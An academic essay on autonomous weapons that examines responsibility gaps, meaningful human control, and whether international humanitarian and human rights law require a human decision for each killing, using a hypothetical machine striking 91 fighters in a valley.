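An army that cannot build a weapon with a conscience can still put a person who has one in charge of it. But the objections to autonomous weapons imply different requirements for that person's role, and an arrangement that meets one requirement may not meet another. The least demanding requirement may be that somebody can answer for each death.

### Who could answer for a machine's crime

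In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

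If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, whoever sends it anyway accepts the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

It is more plausible to hold the officer who launched the machine responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that they can also be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her.

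Blaming the machine would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. An army that sent such a machine to war would be risking a new kind of soldier instead of a human one.

Sparrow finds the same problem with child soldiers. A child with a rifle acts too independently for his commander to control him, but is too young to be fully responsible for what he does. Sparrow expects machines to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. An army could declare that the officer who launches a machine is always responsible for what it does, but then it might punish her for things she could not control.

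Sparrow thinks this matters partly because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them, but also because respect for the dead requires it. If morality governs war at all, the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, or can at least fairly be held responsible. Otherwise it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Sparrow means this to cover all deaths in war, not only crimes, so the 91 fighters whom the perfect machine kills in the valley would be owed it too.

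The officer who launched the perfect machine seems able to meet this demand. Blaming her looked unfair because the machine might do something she had not sent it to do, and the perfect machine never does. She can tell a dead man's widow that she sent it because the men in the valley were fighting, and that it killed him because he was one of them. She can't explain why it struck him before his neighbour, but an artillery officer couldn't either. Sparrow could reply that the machine's independence breaks the link between her and the death, however reliable the machine is. He says that a child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb, yet nobody controls the child. But his reason is that the child might still kill the wrong person. The perfect machine would not, so his argument about responsibility depends on accuracy more than it first appears to.

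### Whether somebody must be to blame

Real machines will make mistakes. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that this creates the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. Their example is Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They think Kony and his adult lieutenants are obviously responsible for the killings. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even someone who nearly is, and that the same applies to officers and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous machine.

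This seems right about Kony, but the case of a careful officer whose well-tested machine still kills a farmer is less clear. Simpson and Müller answer with the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality requires of a system given its value, its cost and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge must carry vehicles of up to five tonnes. If it collapses under a seven-tonne truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money.

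A drug's tolerance level is a rate of side effects, so one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug exceeds it. Simpson and Müller think weapons could work similarly. Governments would set the standard and test weapons against it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. If the standard allowed a machine to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that death.

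Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but distinguish it from a gap in responsibility. A drug company can be responsible for a side effect, and may owe compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. This distinction answers much of Sparrow's objection. The farmer's relatives could learn who sent the machine and why, and receive compensation, even if no one deserved punishment.

Simpson and Müller think the important question is whether the army may impose the risk at all. They do not think reducing the number of deaths is enough, and they explain why with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death.

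| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

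Protecting most people by endangering a few causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it multiplies the risk for one million people by five. Removing the risk for half the population benefits everyone, though unequally. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could do the same, because the attacker's soldiers would no longer be in danger and enemy civilians would be in less danger than before. They therefore require that the machines expose noncombatants to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. The imperfect machine in the valley meets the first requirement, since it cuts each civilian's risk from 2% to 1%.

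They compare such a machine to a dam that might burst but is less dangerous than the floods it prevents. But the people who build a dam do not cause the floods, while the army that offers the machine also commands the crew that would otherwise kill 38 civilians. Sparrow's objection to judging machines by soldiers' actual record applies here too, since an army with a careless crew could meet the first condition with a rather poor machine. Requiring the best feasible technology would not fully solve this, because a well-trained crew might still be safer.

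None of this helps the 91, because Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint against being killed. They answer the worry about respect separately, arguing that convention partly determines what counts as disrespectful, and they expect people to get used to robots as they got used to artillery. But people can get used to things they should still object to.

### What makes control meaningful

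Many people want a person to control the weapon, not just someone who can answer for a death afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. She is present and her act causes the shot, but she has no real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also exclude an operator who does not understand what her system can do, or who cannot respond properly in the circumstances. Scholars agree less about what would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Asaro thinks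 a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons can be enough. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, call meaningful human control relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to make the idea of meaningful human control precise with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street may know that he ought to help but be unable to go outside, so the process behind his inaction does not respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat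 a weapon as part of the process by which a person acts, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons are about. If an officer would not attack a building with children inside, the system must be able to detect children and hold its fire. If her reasons changed, the system would have to behave differently. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control theory in engineering, which is about how a controller causally affects a system. Tracking is about whether the system's behaviour stays in line with people's reasons.

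Tracking also requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon might make no mistakes in the valley because only the fighters there wear green caps. It would still fail the tracking condition, because it would kill a shepherd who had borrowed a cap.

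Their other condition is tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes their requirement that a system's actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or uses it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The theory also requires people to accept responsibility for the processes they rely on, so someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

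This is a good reply to much of what Sparrow says about the officer. If she understands how unpredictable her machine is and launches it anyway, she has in effect tossed the coin. If she could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may go back to the designers, as it may when a pilot relies on a defective collision-avoidance system. If nobody understood the machine well enough, there is a responsibility gap, but this shows that the army should not have used that machine, not that every autonomous weapon would create a gap.

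### Control without choosing the target

The perfect machine in the valley can meet both conditions. Suppose the officer has trained with it, knows what it responds to, accepts responsibility for using it, and launches it because the people it will attack are fighting. If one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands, the machine spares him. If she had wanted to attack only the mortar crews, it would have left the riflemen alone. The machine therefore tracks her reasons, and its conduct traces back to her, but nobody has chosen any of the 91 people it kills.

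Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary, so meeting both does not strictly prove that control is meaningful. But neither condition requires a person to choose each target. They even allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of its operator.

Much depends on which reasons are relevant. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not target her, though an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so. A machine that followed only the law would not track the soldiers' reason for sparing her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that moral disagreement may lead people to disagree about whether a system tracks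 the right reasons. Their account therefore cannot settle whether each target needs a human judge, because people who disagree about that can also disagree about whether individual judgement is among the relevant reasons.

Eggert's work on moral receptiveness, which predates her chapter *Rethinking ‘Meaningful Human Control’* (Routledge, 2024), suggests a criticism of tracking, because a machine can behave as someone with good reasons would want without wanting to do the right thing. Adding a supervisor who makes no judgement herself would not be enough either. A defender could answer that the officer has already made the moral judgement and the machine only finds the people it applies to. This answer is more plausible on an empty plain than in a crowded city, where each strike may raise a new question about proportionality.

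Some writers would look for control much earlier. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* imagines a strike that kills six noncombatants, after which everyone asks whether the operator had control. The essay argues that they should also ask about the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area. Looking at these earlier decisions is a sensible way to prevent mistakes and assign responsibility, because the designers and planner had more time to think than the operator. But they knew less about whoever would be killed. If control is spread over a weapon's whole life, many people may be answerable for a death without any of them having considered the person who died.

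### Four arrangements in the valley

An army could involve a person in the valley strikes in at least four ways. So that differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison, assume that each arrangement leads to strikes on the same 91 fighters and nobody else.

Suppose first that a drone pilot selects each target, and the weapon only flies to the man she has chosen. She causes his death, can judge whether to attack him, and can answer for the attack. She can also attack him because of what he in particular is doing. People who demand a human decision usually have this arrangement in mind, and it is not an AWS. It allows the pilot to exercise judgement and show regard for the man, though she may do neither if she is bored or hateful.

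Software that proposes targets for the pilot to approve is a decision-support system. Nobody dies without her approval, but she depends on the software for her view of the man. Sparrow described this problem in 2007. A fighter pilot may act on a display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and if the display is wrong, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the result. Pfaff, in The Strategy Bridge, says that software which takes over part of the decision mediates the relation between attacker and target even if it doesn't break it. He thinks a person deciding to harm someone can look for reasons not to, while a machine is limited to reasons for harming them. Software could also display reasons against an attack, such as signs that a man is wounded. If it doesn't, it will show the pilot only a ready-made case for killing him.

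Under a veto, the machine attacks unless a supervisor stops it. If she faints at her desk, 91 people die, whereas nobody would die if the machine needed her approval for each strike. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to consider each man and the machine strikes one every five seconds. It will finish in under eight minutes, and she will have considered about 15 of them. If it had to wait for her approval, she could take about 45 minutes and consider them all. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that adding a person does little if she must supervise a system that is far too fast for her. If she doesn't stop a strike, that doesn't show that she judged the man and decided to let him die, because she may have been considering someone else.

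The supervisor in the valley may still get the blame. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls soldiers "cooked" when their role in a decision system is so reduced that they no longer understand or control what is happening. Such soldiers take the blame without really being responsible. The supervisor is responsible for launching the machine, if she understood it and launched it freely, but not for failing to stop a strike she had no time to consider.

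Finally, a commander might specify the type of target, the area and the hours of the attack, and then leave the machine to find its own targets, as the officer with the perfect machine does. Dan Saxon, in *AI in Military*, warns that a commander who does this may lose the chance to take further precautions or to judge proportionality. Nothing goes wrong in the valley, so the officer loses only the chance to change her mind, but all she has judged is that fighters in this place may be killed.

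| Arrangement | Causation | Judgement | Responsibility | Interpersonal regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects each target | Yes | Yes, if she considers whether to attack him | Yes | Possible |
| A person approves each proposal | Yes | Yes, if she has the time and information to refuse | Yes, unless the software misled her through no fault of hers | Possible, though the software shapes her view of him |
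| A person can veto | Yes, by launching the machine | Only of the targets she considers | For the launch, yes; for not stopping a strike, only if she realistically could have | Possible for those she considers; for the rest, only if a general intention is enough |
| A commander sets type, area and time | Yes, by launching the machine | Only of a kind of target | Yes, if she understands the machine and uses it within its limits | Only if a general intention is enough |

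A person can cause a death and be responsible for it without choosing the individual target. If all that matters is that someone can answer for each death, it is enough for a commander to set limits in advance, provided that the machine is reliable and the commander understands it. But if each person targeted is owed an individual judgement, a human must either select the target or have enough time to consider it before approving the attack. A veto would be enough on this second view only if the machine slowed to the supervisor's pace, and a veto that slow would lose most of its advantage over approval.

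Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to a single standard of human control for all weapons because milder control may be enough for some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets. A rocket carries nobody who could be owed a judgement. They also find it deeply problematic to leave a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians. Pfaff suggests that a state should not use a weapon in enemy territory if it would not use it in its own. This test is a good way to expose indifference to foreign civilians, but it is little help with the 91. A government might accept the machine in a rebel-held valley of its own because the machine would spare the villagers.

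### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes a way to make limits set in advance more demanding. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before sending out a machine that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise.

The commander would first work through many simulated situations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a fast engagement, or speed up a patrol that takes weeks, so that she could follow each decision. The directive would then record what the machine can do, the conditions and missions she has authorised it for, the risks she accepts, and who is responsible for what. It should also cover failures to act, for example whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position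 to help people on a stranded boat. The machine would keep records for later review. Devitt holds that the commander can be responsible only if she decides freely, has the relevant information, and is capable of the task. A commander who received only selected facts would not meet this standard.

Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much of the evidence suggests that advance care directives do little to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. She answers that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. Restricting its functions helps, but following the directive exactly may not. If directives fail because circumstances change, the machine will repeat the mistake in every situation the commander failed to foresee.

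A patient's directive also has authority because it concerns her own body, whereas the commander's concerns other people, who have agreed to nothing. The commander's directive can show who authorised their deaths and why, which is Devitt's purpose for it. She argues only that any justified use of an AWS should have one. Writing it could also involve a good deal of moral thought. A commander who spent a day deciding whether the machine should spare conscripts who run away would have given such men more thought than a pilot who approves a strike in ten seconds, but would never have considered any particular one of them.

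## What existing law requires of a human decision-maker

Devitt's directive would let a commander make her decisions about an attack before it begins. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, want the law to require a person who can intervene during the attack, but they accept that no rule of IHL expressly does so. Anyone who thinks existing law already requires such a person has to infer this from rules that states wrote with human attackers in mind.

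A rule written for human decision-makers might require a human decision for its own sake. Or it might require only a lawful result, and assume a human because nothing else could produce that result. In the second case, a machine that produced the result would satisfy the law. The main sources also differ a good deal in legal force.

| Source | Operative words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), Article 57 | "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" | Binds more than 170 states, though not the United States, Israel or India; custom binds the others to much the same core |
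| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), Article 6 | "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life" | Binds its parties, which include most states but not China |
| Human Rights Committee, General Comment 36 (2019) | "lacking in human compassion and judgment" | An expert body's reading of the Covenant; influential but not binding |
| Christof Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council (2013) | Calls for national moratoria | A recommendation |
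| German Constitutional Court, aviation security judgment (2006) | Forbids treating passengers as mere objects | Binds German authorities only |
| Martens clause (1899, repeated in 1977) | "the dictates of public conscience" | Part of binding treaties, but lawyers dispute its effect |

### Duties of those who plan or decide

Article 57 of the Protocol is the most promising textual basis for requiring a human decision-maker. It places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine cannot hold legal duties, so this phrase must refer to people. Proportionality also depends on the harm someone expects and the advantage they anticipate.

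But the text requires people to decide on an attack, and an attack may include many strikes. The officer who sends the perfect machine into the valley has planned and decided on an attack. She can check that the fighters are there, compare the expected harm with the military gain, and choose a weapon that spares the villagers. If the whole operation is one attack, Article 57 does not require a separate decision about each of the 91 men, but it does if each strike is a separate attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading.

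The duty to call off an attack is harder to assign to a particular person. Article 57 requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is protected, but it does not specify who must notice or who must act. A machine that stops by itself when a man raises his hands might satisfy this duty. When Switzerland joined the Protocol, it entered a reservation, later withdrawn, that the detailed duties bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. Even on that narrow reading a person decides, but that officer may be far from whoever fires.

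Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, finds an implicit requirement for human judgement in the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. His reason, quoted by Perišić, is that the very nature of IHL presupposes human combatants. IHL surely does presuppose them, but a presupposition is weaker than a requirement. The Protocol has no sentence about weapons equivalent to the rule in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", which states had to amend to allow automated driving.

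Article 57 also exists to protect civilians. If no civilian is near and the machine never strikes anyone who is out of the fight, the 91 have very little basis for complaint under the article, regardless of who has to apply it.

### Lieblich and Benvenisti on discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) look for the missing requirement in administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. Lieblich (2016) presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. Lawyers once saw war as a struggle between whole nations, in which a state owed the enemy's citizens no individual consideration. Today the typical war is between an advanced military and an armed group, in a territory whose government can't protect its residents. Lieblich thinks the attacker's power over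 those residents is a form of government and carries some of the same duties.

One of those duties is to exercise discretion. An official who has a discretionary power must consider each case and may not commit herself to a decision beforehand. Lieblich reads the words "constant care" as imposing this duty on commanders and their subordinates, who must go on exercising discretion until the last moment before they fire. He argues that an AWS cannot do this for them because it follows set algorithms and cannot reflect on its own reasoning, so whoever deploys it has fixed the decision in advance. He objects to this because a person whose life is at stake deserves to have his own case considered, and because in a situation as complicated as war, decisions fixed in advance will turn out badly in the long run.

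The officer could answer that she used her discretion when she launched the machine. Lieblich replies that she probably could not predict how it would operate. He argues that if she could predict this exactly, the machine would be too simple to comply with IHL, and that if somebody could adjust it up to the last minute, it might not be autonomous at all. The claim about simplicity seems hasty, because the officer in the valley can foresee what kind of people the perfect machine will strike, though not which ones. Lieblich needs an argument that this foresight is not enough, and only his first reason, about considering each person's case, provides one.

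He cites an English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, for the rule that public bodies must not fetter their own discretion. The government paid grants towards new industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The perfect machine also applies an excellent rule, but it cannot consider anything new. It takes account of surrender because somebody anticipated surrender, but it would not consider a reason that nobody had anticipated. A ministry that did the same would be acting unlawfully in England. However, a ministry also has to let people make their case, and no army gives enemy soldiers that opportunity before it shoots them, so the case gives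 him less support than he needs.

Soldiers, too, often act on decisions that others have fixed in advance. A sentry ordered to fire on any enemy soldier crossing a bridge is not supposed to reconsider whether to fire each time, and the order is partly meant to prevent that. She has to refuse only if the order is plainly unlawful. She can still hesitate or disobey, so her orders bind her less tightly than a program binds a machine. But if the law required fresh discretion before every shot, much of ordinary military discipline would violate it.

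Lieblich anticipates the comparison with shells and mines. Circumstances will hardly change before a shell lands, while an autonomous weapon may search for targets for hours. He thinks a mine may be indiscriminate precisely because it fixes a decision in advance, but a sensible commander at least knows that a mine has no judgment, and so uses it with care. An autonomous weapon appears to exercise judgment, which may tempt her to stop using her own. These are good reasons for caution, but the point about time supports a limit on how long the weapon runs. If it finished its work within a minute of launch, the objection would apply to it about as much as to a shell.

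The argument is mainly about civilians, and Lieblich admits that extending it to enemy soldiers looks strange at first. Lawyers have traditionally read the law as letting an army attack soldiers because of their status, which leaves little to decide about each one. He answers that attacking them is morally justified because they are presumably dangerous, so some discretion has to remain, for instance in judging whether a soldier is *hors de combat*. He also points to a growing view that armies should capture people when they can. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army must arrest rather than kill civilians who take part in hostilities, where arrest is possible, and some scholars would extend the duty to soldiers.

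The perfect machine already recognises everyone who is *hors de combat*. If the law came to require capture as well, a perfect machine would have to recognise anyone an army could capture. Both examples are therefore about accuracy. The only claim left to the 91 is that each of them deserves individual consideration, even if it would change nothing. People who apply for licences or benefits have that claim under administrative law, but Lieblich and Benvenisti have to show that enemy fighters have it too.

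### Permission without obligation

Shany and Shereshevsky start instead from the fact that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. They retell George Orwell's story of holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War because the enemy soldier in front of him was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but the man looked to him like a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies of machines would always use as much force as the law allows against every lawful target.

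One argument for keeping a human decision-maker rests on the value of choice itself, even a choice made on a whim, because it means that nobody's fate is settled in advance and a targeted soldier can hope to be spared. Unlike the usual argument from mercy, it does not depend on soldiers being kind, so it avoids weighing their compassion against their cruelty. But it is odd to value an open outcome so highly when one possible outcome is murder.

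As with mercy, the officer can exercise some of this choice before launch, through her orders. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine programmed to hold back would weaken their case. They say their argument rests on the ethos of IHL rather than on one of its rules, and they accept that a great reduction in suffering from using a machine could outweigh it. They would rather states wrote a new rule than have lawyers stretch the existing ones.

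### The right to life in war and in policing

Human rights law is a possible source of a duty owed to each person, since it protects individuals against states and continues to apply during armed conflict. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a non-binding resolution, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons. But the right to life forbids only arbitrary killing, and what counts as arbitrary depends on the setting. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that IHL supplies the test in armed conflict because it is the *lex specialis*, the law made specially for that situation. Human Rights Watch likewise uses distinction and proportionality to decide which killings in war are arbitrary.

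| | Armed conflict | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be killed | Combatants, because of their status, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Someone whose own conduct poses a grave and imminent threat, usually to life |
| Alternatives to killing | No generally accepted duty to capture first | Lethal force only as a last resort |
| Warning | Before attacks that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit | Normally required, with time to obey |
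| Danger to bystanders | Lawful if not excessive compared with the military advantage | Planners must keep any risk to life to a minimum |

Suppose that 40 of the 91 fighters are asleep in a barn. In a war, the machine may kill them. If they were a criminal gang and the police could surround the barn, killing them would be unlawful, whether a machine or a marksman did it. Following the law of war perfectly would therefore not make a machine fit for police work. It would also need to judge whether a threat was imminent and whether anything short of killing would stop it, and then warn people and wait for a response. Human Rights Watch adds that machines would have difficulty telling a peaceful protest from a violent one.

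These differences make human judgement much more important in policing, but mostly because the test is harder to apply. The right to life would apply to the 91 only if it required human judgement even when the answer is correct.

### Heyns and Asaro on human deliberation

Heyns made that claim in his 2013 report as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He argued that even if machines could comply with IHL and saved lives overall, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In his view, a person should have deliberated about each life lost and taken responsibility for it. Perišić reports that he also thought such decisions call for compassion and intuition, which people might show but machines certainly will not.

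In legal terms, the argument is that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary. A killing can be arbitrary because the law gives no ground for it, or because nobody thought about it. The argument uses the second sense, which human rights law sometimes recognizes. A state that jails a guilty man without any hearing has detained him arbitrarily, even if a court would have convicted him. But a soldier does not hold a hearing before she shoots, and if IHL determines what is arbitrary in war, a man killed because he is fighting has not been killed arbitrarily. Heyns asked states for moratoria on testing, making and using the weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records in part. Asking for a moratorium makes more sense if the law is unsettled than if the weapons are already illegal.

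Asaro argues that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". He thinks due process includes a right to question the rules themselves, and whether they suit the circumstances, before someone who can understand the objection, which a machine applying the rules cannot do. He would apply the same reasoning to automated arrest, deportation and eviction.

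The argument is very good for eviction. A tenant whom a computer evicts by mistake, or under a rule that makes no sense in her case, needs a person who can see this and stop it. The argument is harder to apply in war, because the human soldier whom Asaro would keep does not offer her target any of this either. The target cannot question the rules or appeal, and may never know the soldier is there. Asaro could reply that the soldier's judgement is the only process a battlefield allows, which makes it more important to keep. That is a reason to value her judgement, but calling it due process stretches the term considerably. Asaro wants a treaty to state the duty explicitly, partly to establish the legal principle that an automated process is not due consideration when a life is at stake.

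### General Comment 36

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, addressed AWS in General Comment 36, when Heyns and Shany were both members. It wrote that developing AWS that lack human compassion and judgement "raises difficult legal and ethical questions" about the right to life, including who would be legally responsible. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law.

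This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon but does not specify what the state must prove. If the right to life requires human judgement, no AWS could pass, and the word "unless" would serve no purpose. If the right requires only lawful results, the perfect machine would pass easily. The same General Comment states that lethal force consistent with IHL is, in general, not arbitrary. The words "in general" leave room for an exception, but the Committee did not say that killing by machine is one.

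Lawyers already use human rights law to protect privacy and personal data in wartime, because IHL barely covers these subjects. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that IHL also does not address the dignity of being killed by a machine, so human rights law could be the *lex specialis* on this point. The comparison is ingenious, but IHL has many rules on killing combatants and almost none on their data. A government could fairly answer that states have already settled when a soldier may be killed. Shany and Shereshevsky are not sure that states would accept their argument, and they note that the Committee raised questions without answering them.

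### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider, circled over the banks of Frankfurt and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but the incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the German parliament to pass a new Aviation Security Act. The act allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone meant to use it against people's lives and nothing else could avert the danger. Several frequent flyers, including lawyers and an airline captain, complained that the state had given itself the power to kill them.

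On 15 February 2006 the Constitutional Court struck the power down on two grounds. The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in such an emergency, and the power violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity. The state would be using the deaths of helpless passengers and crew to save other people, which treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation. The court rejected the suggestion that anyone who boards a plane has agreed to this. It held that people with only minutes to live are still entitled to protection, and that regarding passengers as part of the weapon also treats them as things. It also noted that the minister might know very little, because reports from a hijacked aircraft are unreliable and can be out of date within minutes.

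The court reached a different conclusion about an aircraft carrying only attackers. It reasoned that shooting down the aircraft would not treat them as objects, because the state would be responding to what they had freely chosen to do and holding them responsible for it. They could also save themselves by giving up the attack. The court therefore found no violation of their dignity, but it struck down the power even for this case because of the limits on using the military.

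The fighters in the valley resemble the hijackers more than the passengers. They die because of what they are doing, and the perfect machine would spare any who surrendered. The comparison is inexact, since a conscript has not freely chosen to fight and a soldier asleep in a barn is not making an attack he could give up. The court was not ruling on war, and its reasoning about free choice would be hard to reconcile with rules that let armies kill such people. But that difficulty applies to any method of killing them.

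The judgment also does not make respect depend on a human decision. The act required a minister to decide, and the court still found that the shooting would violate the passengers' dignity. It found that the shooting would not violate the attackers' dignity, because of the reason for shooting at them. The court was not considering autonomous weapons and did not say that only a person can respond to another person's choices, though someone could argue that. Its ban on treating people as objects would count heavily against a machine that deliberately killed civilians to save others, but it gives much less help to the 91.

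### Whether the Martens clause can ban a weapon

If no specific rule is enough, the Martens clause remains. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 could not agree on how to treat inhabitants who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed wording to prevent anyone from inferring that people outside the written rules had no protection. In cases that no treaty covers, the 1977 version of the clause keeps "civilians and combatants" under the protection of principles derived from custom, humanity and public conscience. Since it names combatants, it could in principle protect the 91.

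On a cautious reading, the clause only confirms that custom still binds states where no treaty applies. On a somewhat bolder reading, it supports choosing the more humane interpretation of an unclear rule. Critics who want the clause by itself to prohibit AWS need a stronger reading still, in which humanity or public conscience is a source of law in its own right.

The International Court of Justice could have adopted that view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology. Yet it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty or custom, and it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented, arguing that the clause had legal force of its own. A weapon that can burn a city seems as strong a candidate as any for a ban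 based on humanity and public conscience alone, so the opinion is discouraging for anyone who hopes for such a ban on a machine that kills only fighters.

Shany and Shereshevsky give an example of lawyers deriving a concrete duty from general principles. In 2009 the ICRC issued guidance that used humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Important states and military lawyers largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that military lawyers can use the same reasoning to derive new freedoms from necessity, as humanitarian lawyers might derive new prohibitions from humanity.

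It is also unclear whether the principle of humanity counts for or against AWS. A government could argue that using the imperfect machine in the valley is the humane choice because it kills half as many civilians as the crew. Public conscience is no easier to establish, and people dispute whether opinion polls are evidence of it. The ICRC (2026) now asks states for a treaty that would prohibit AWS designed or used to target people directly, which would be less necessary if the clause already prohibited them.

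### Law that regulates results

Other lawyers think existing law is clear enough and leaves the means of compliance to states. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) is the usual reference for this view. As Lieblich reports them, they hold that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if every use of it would be unlawful, and that an AWS could lawfully attack combatants in a desert or on the open sea. They add that humans still exercise discretion, since programmers exercise some when they build the machine and a commander exercises more when she deploys it. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who similarly hold that a machine's selecting and engaging a target does not by itself violate the law of armed conflict.

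Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards. Michael Schmitt replies that if they can't, customary law already makes them unlawful and no ban is needed. His reply works against objections about accuracy, although a clear ban might still be easier to enforce than a general standard. It does not answer the objection that the standards themselves leave something out.

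States party to the Protocol must also review each new weapon under Article 36, to determine whether the Protocol or any other applicable rule would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". As Perišić points out, the applicable rules include human rights law. A reviewer could therefore ask whether the right to life requires a human decision, but Article 36 doesn't settle the question.

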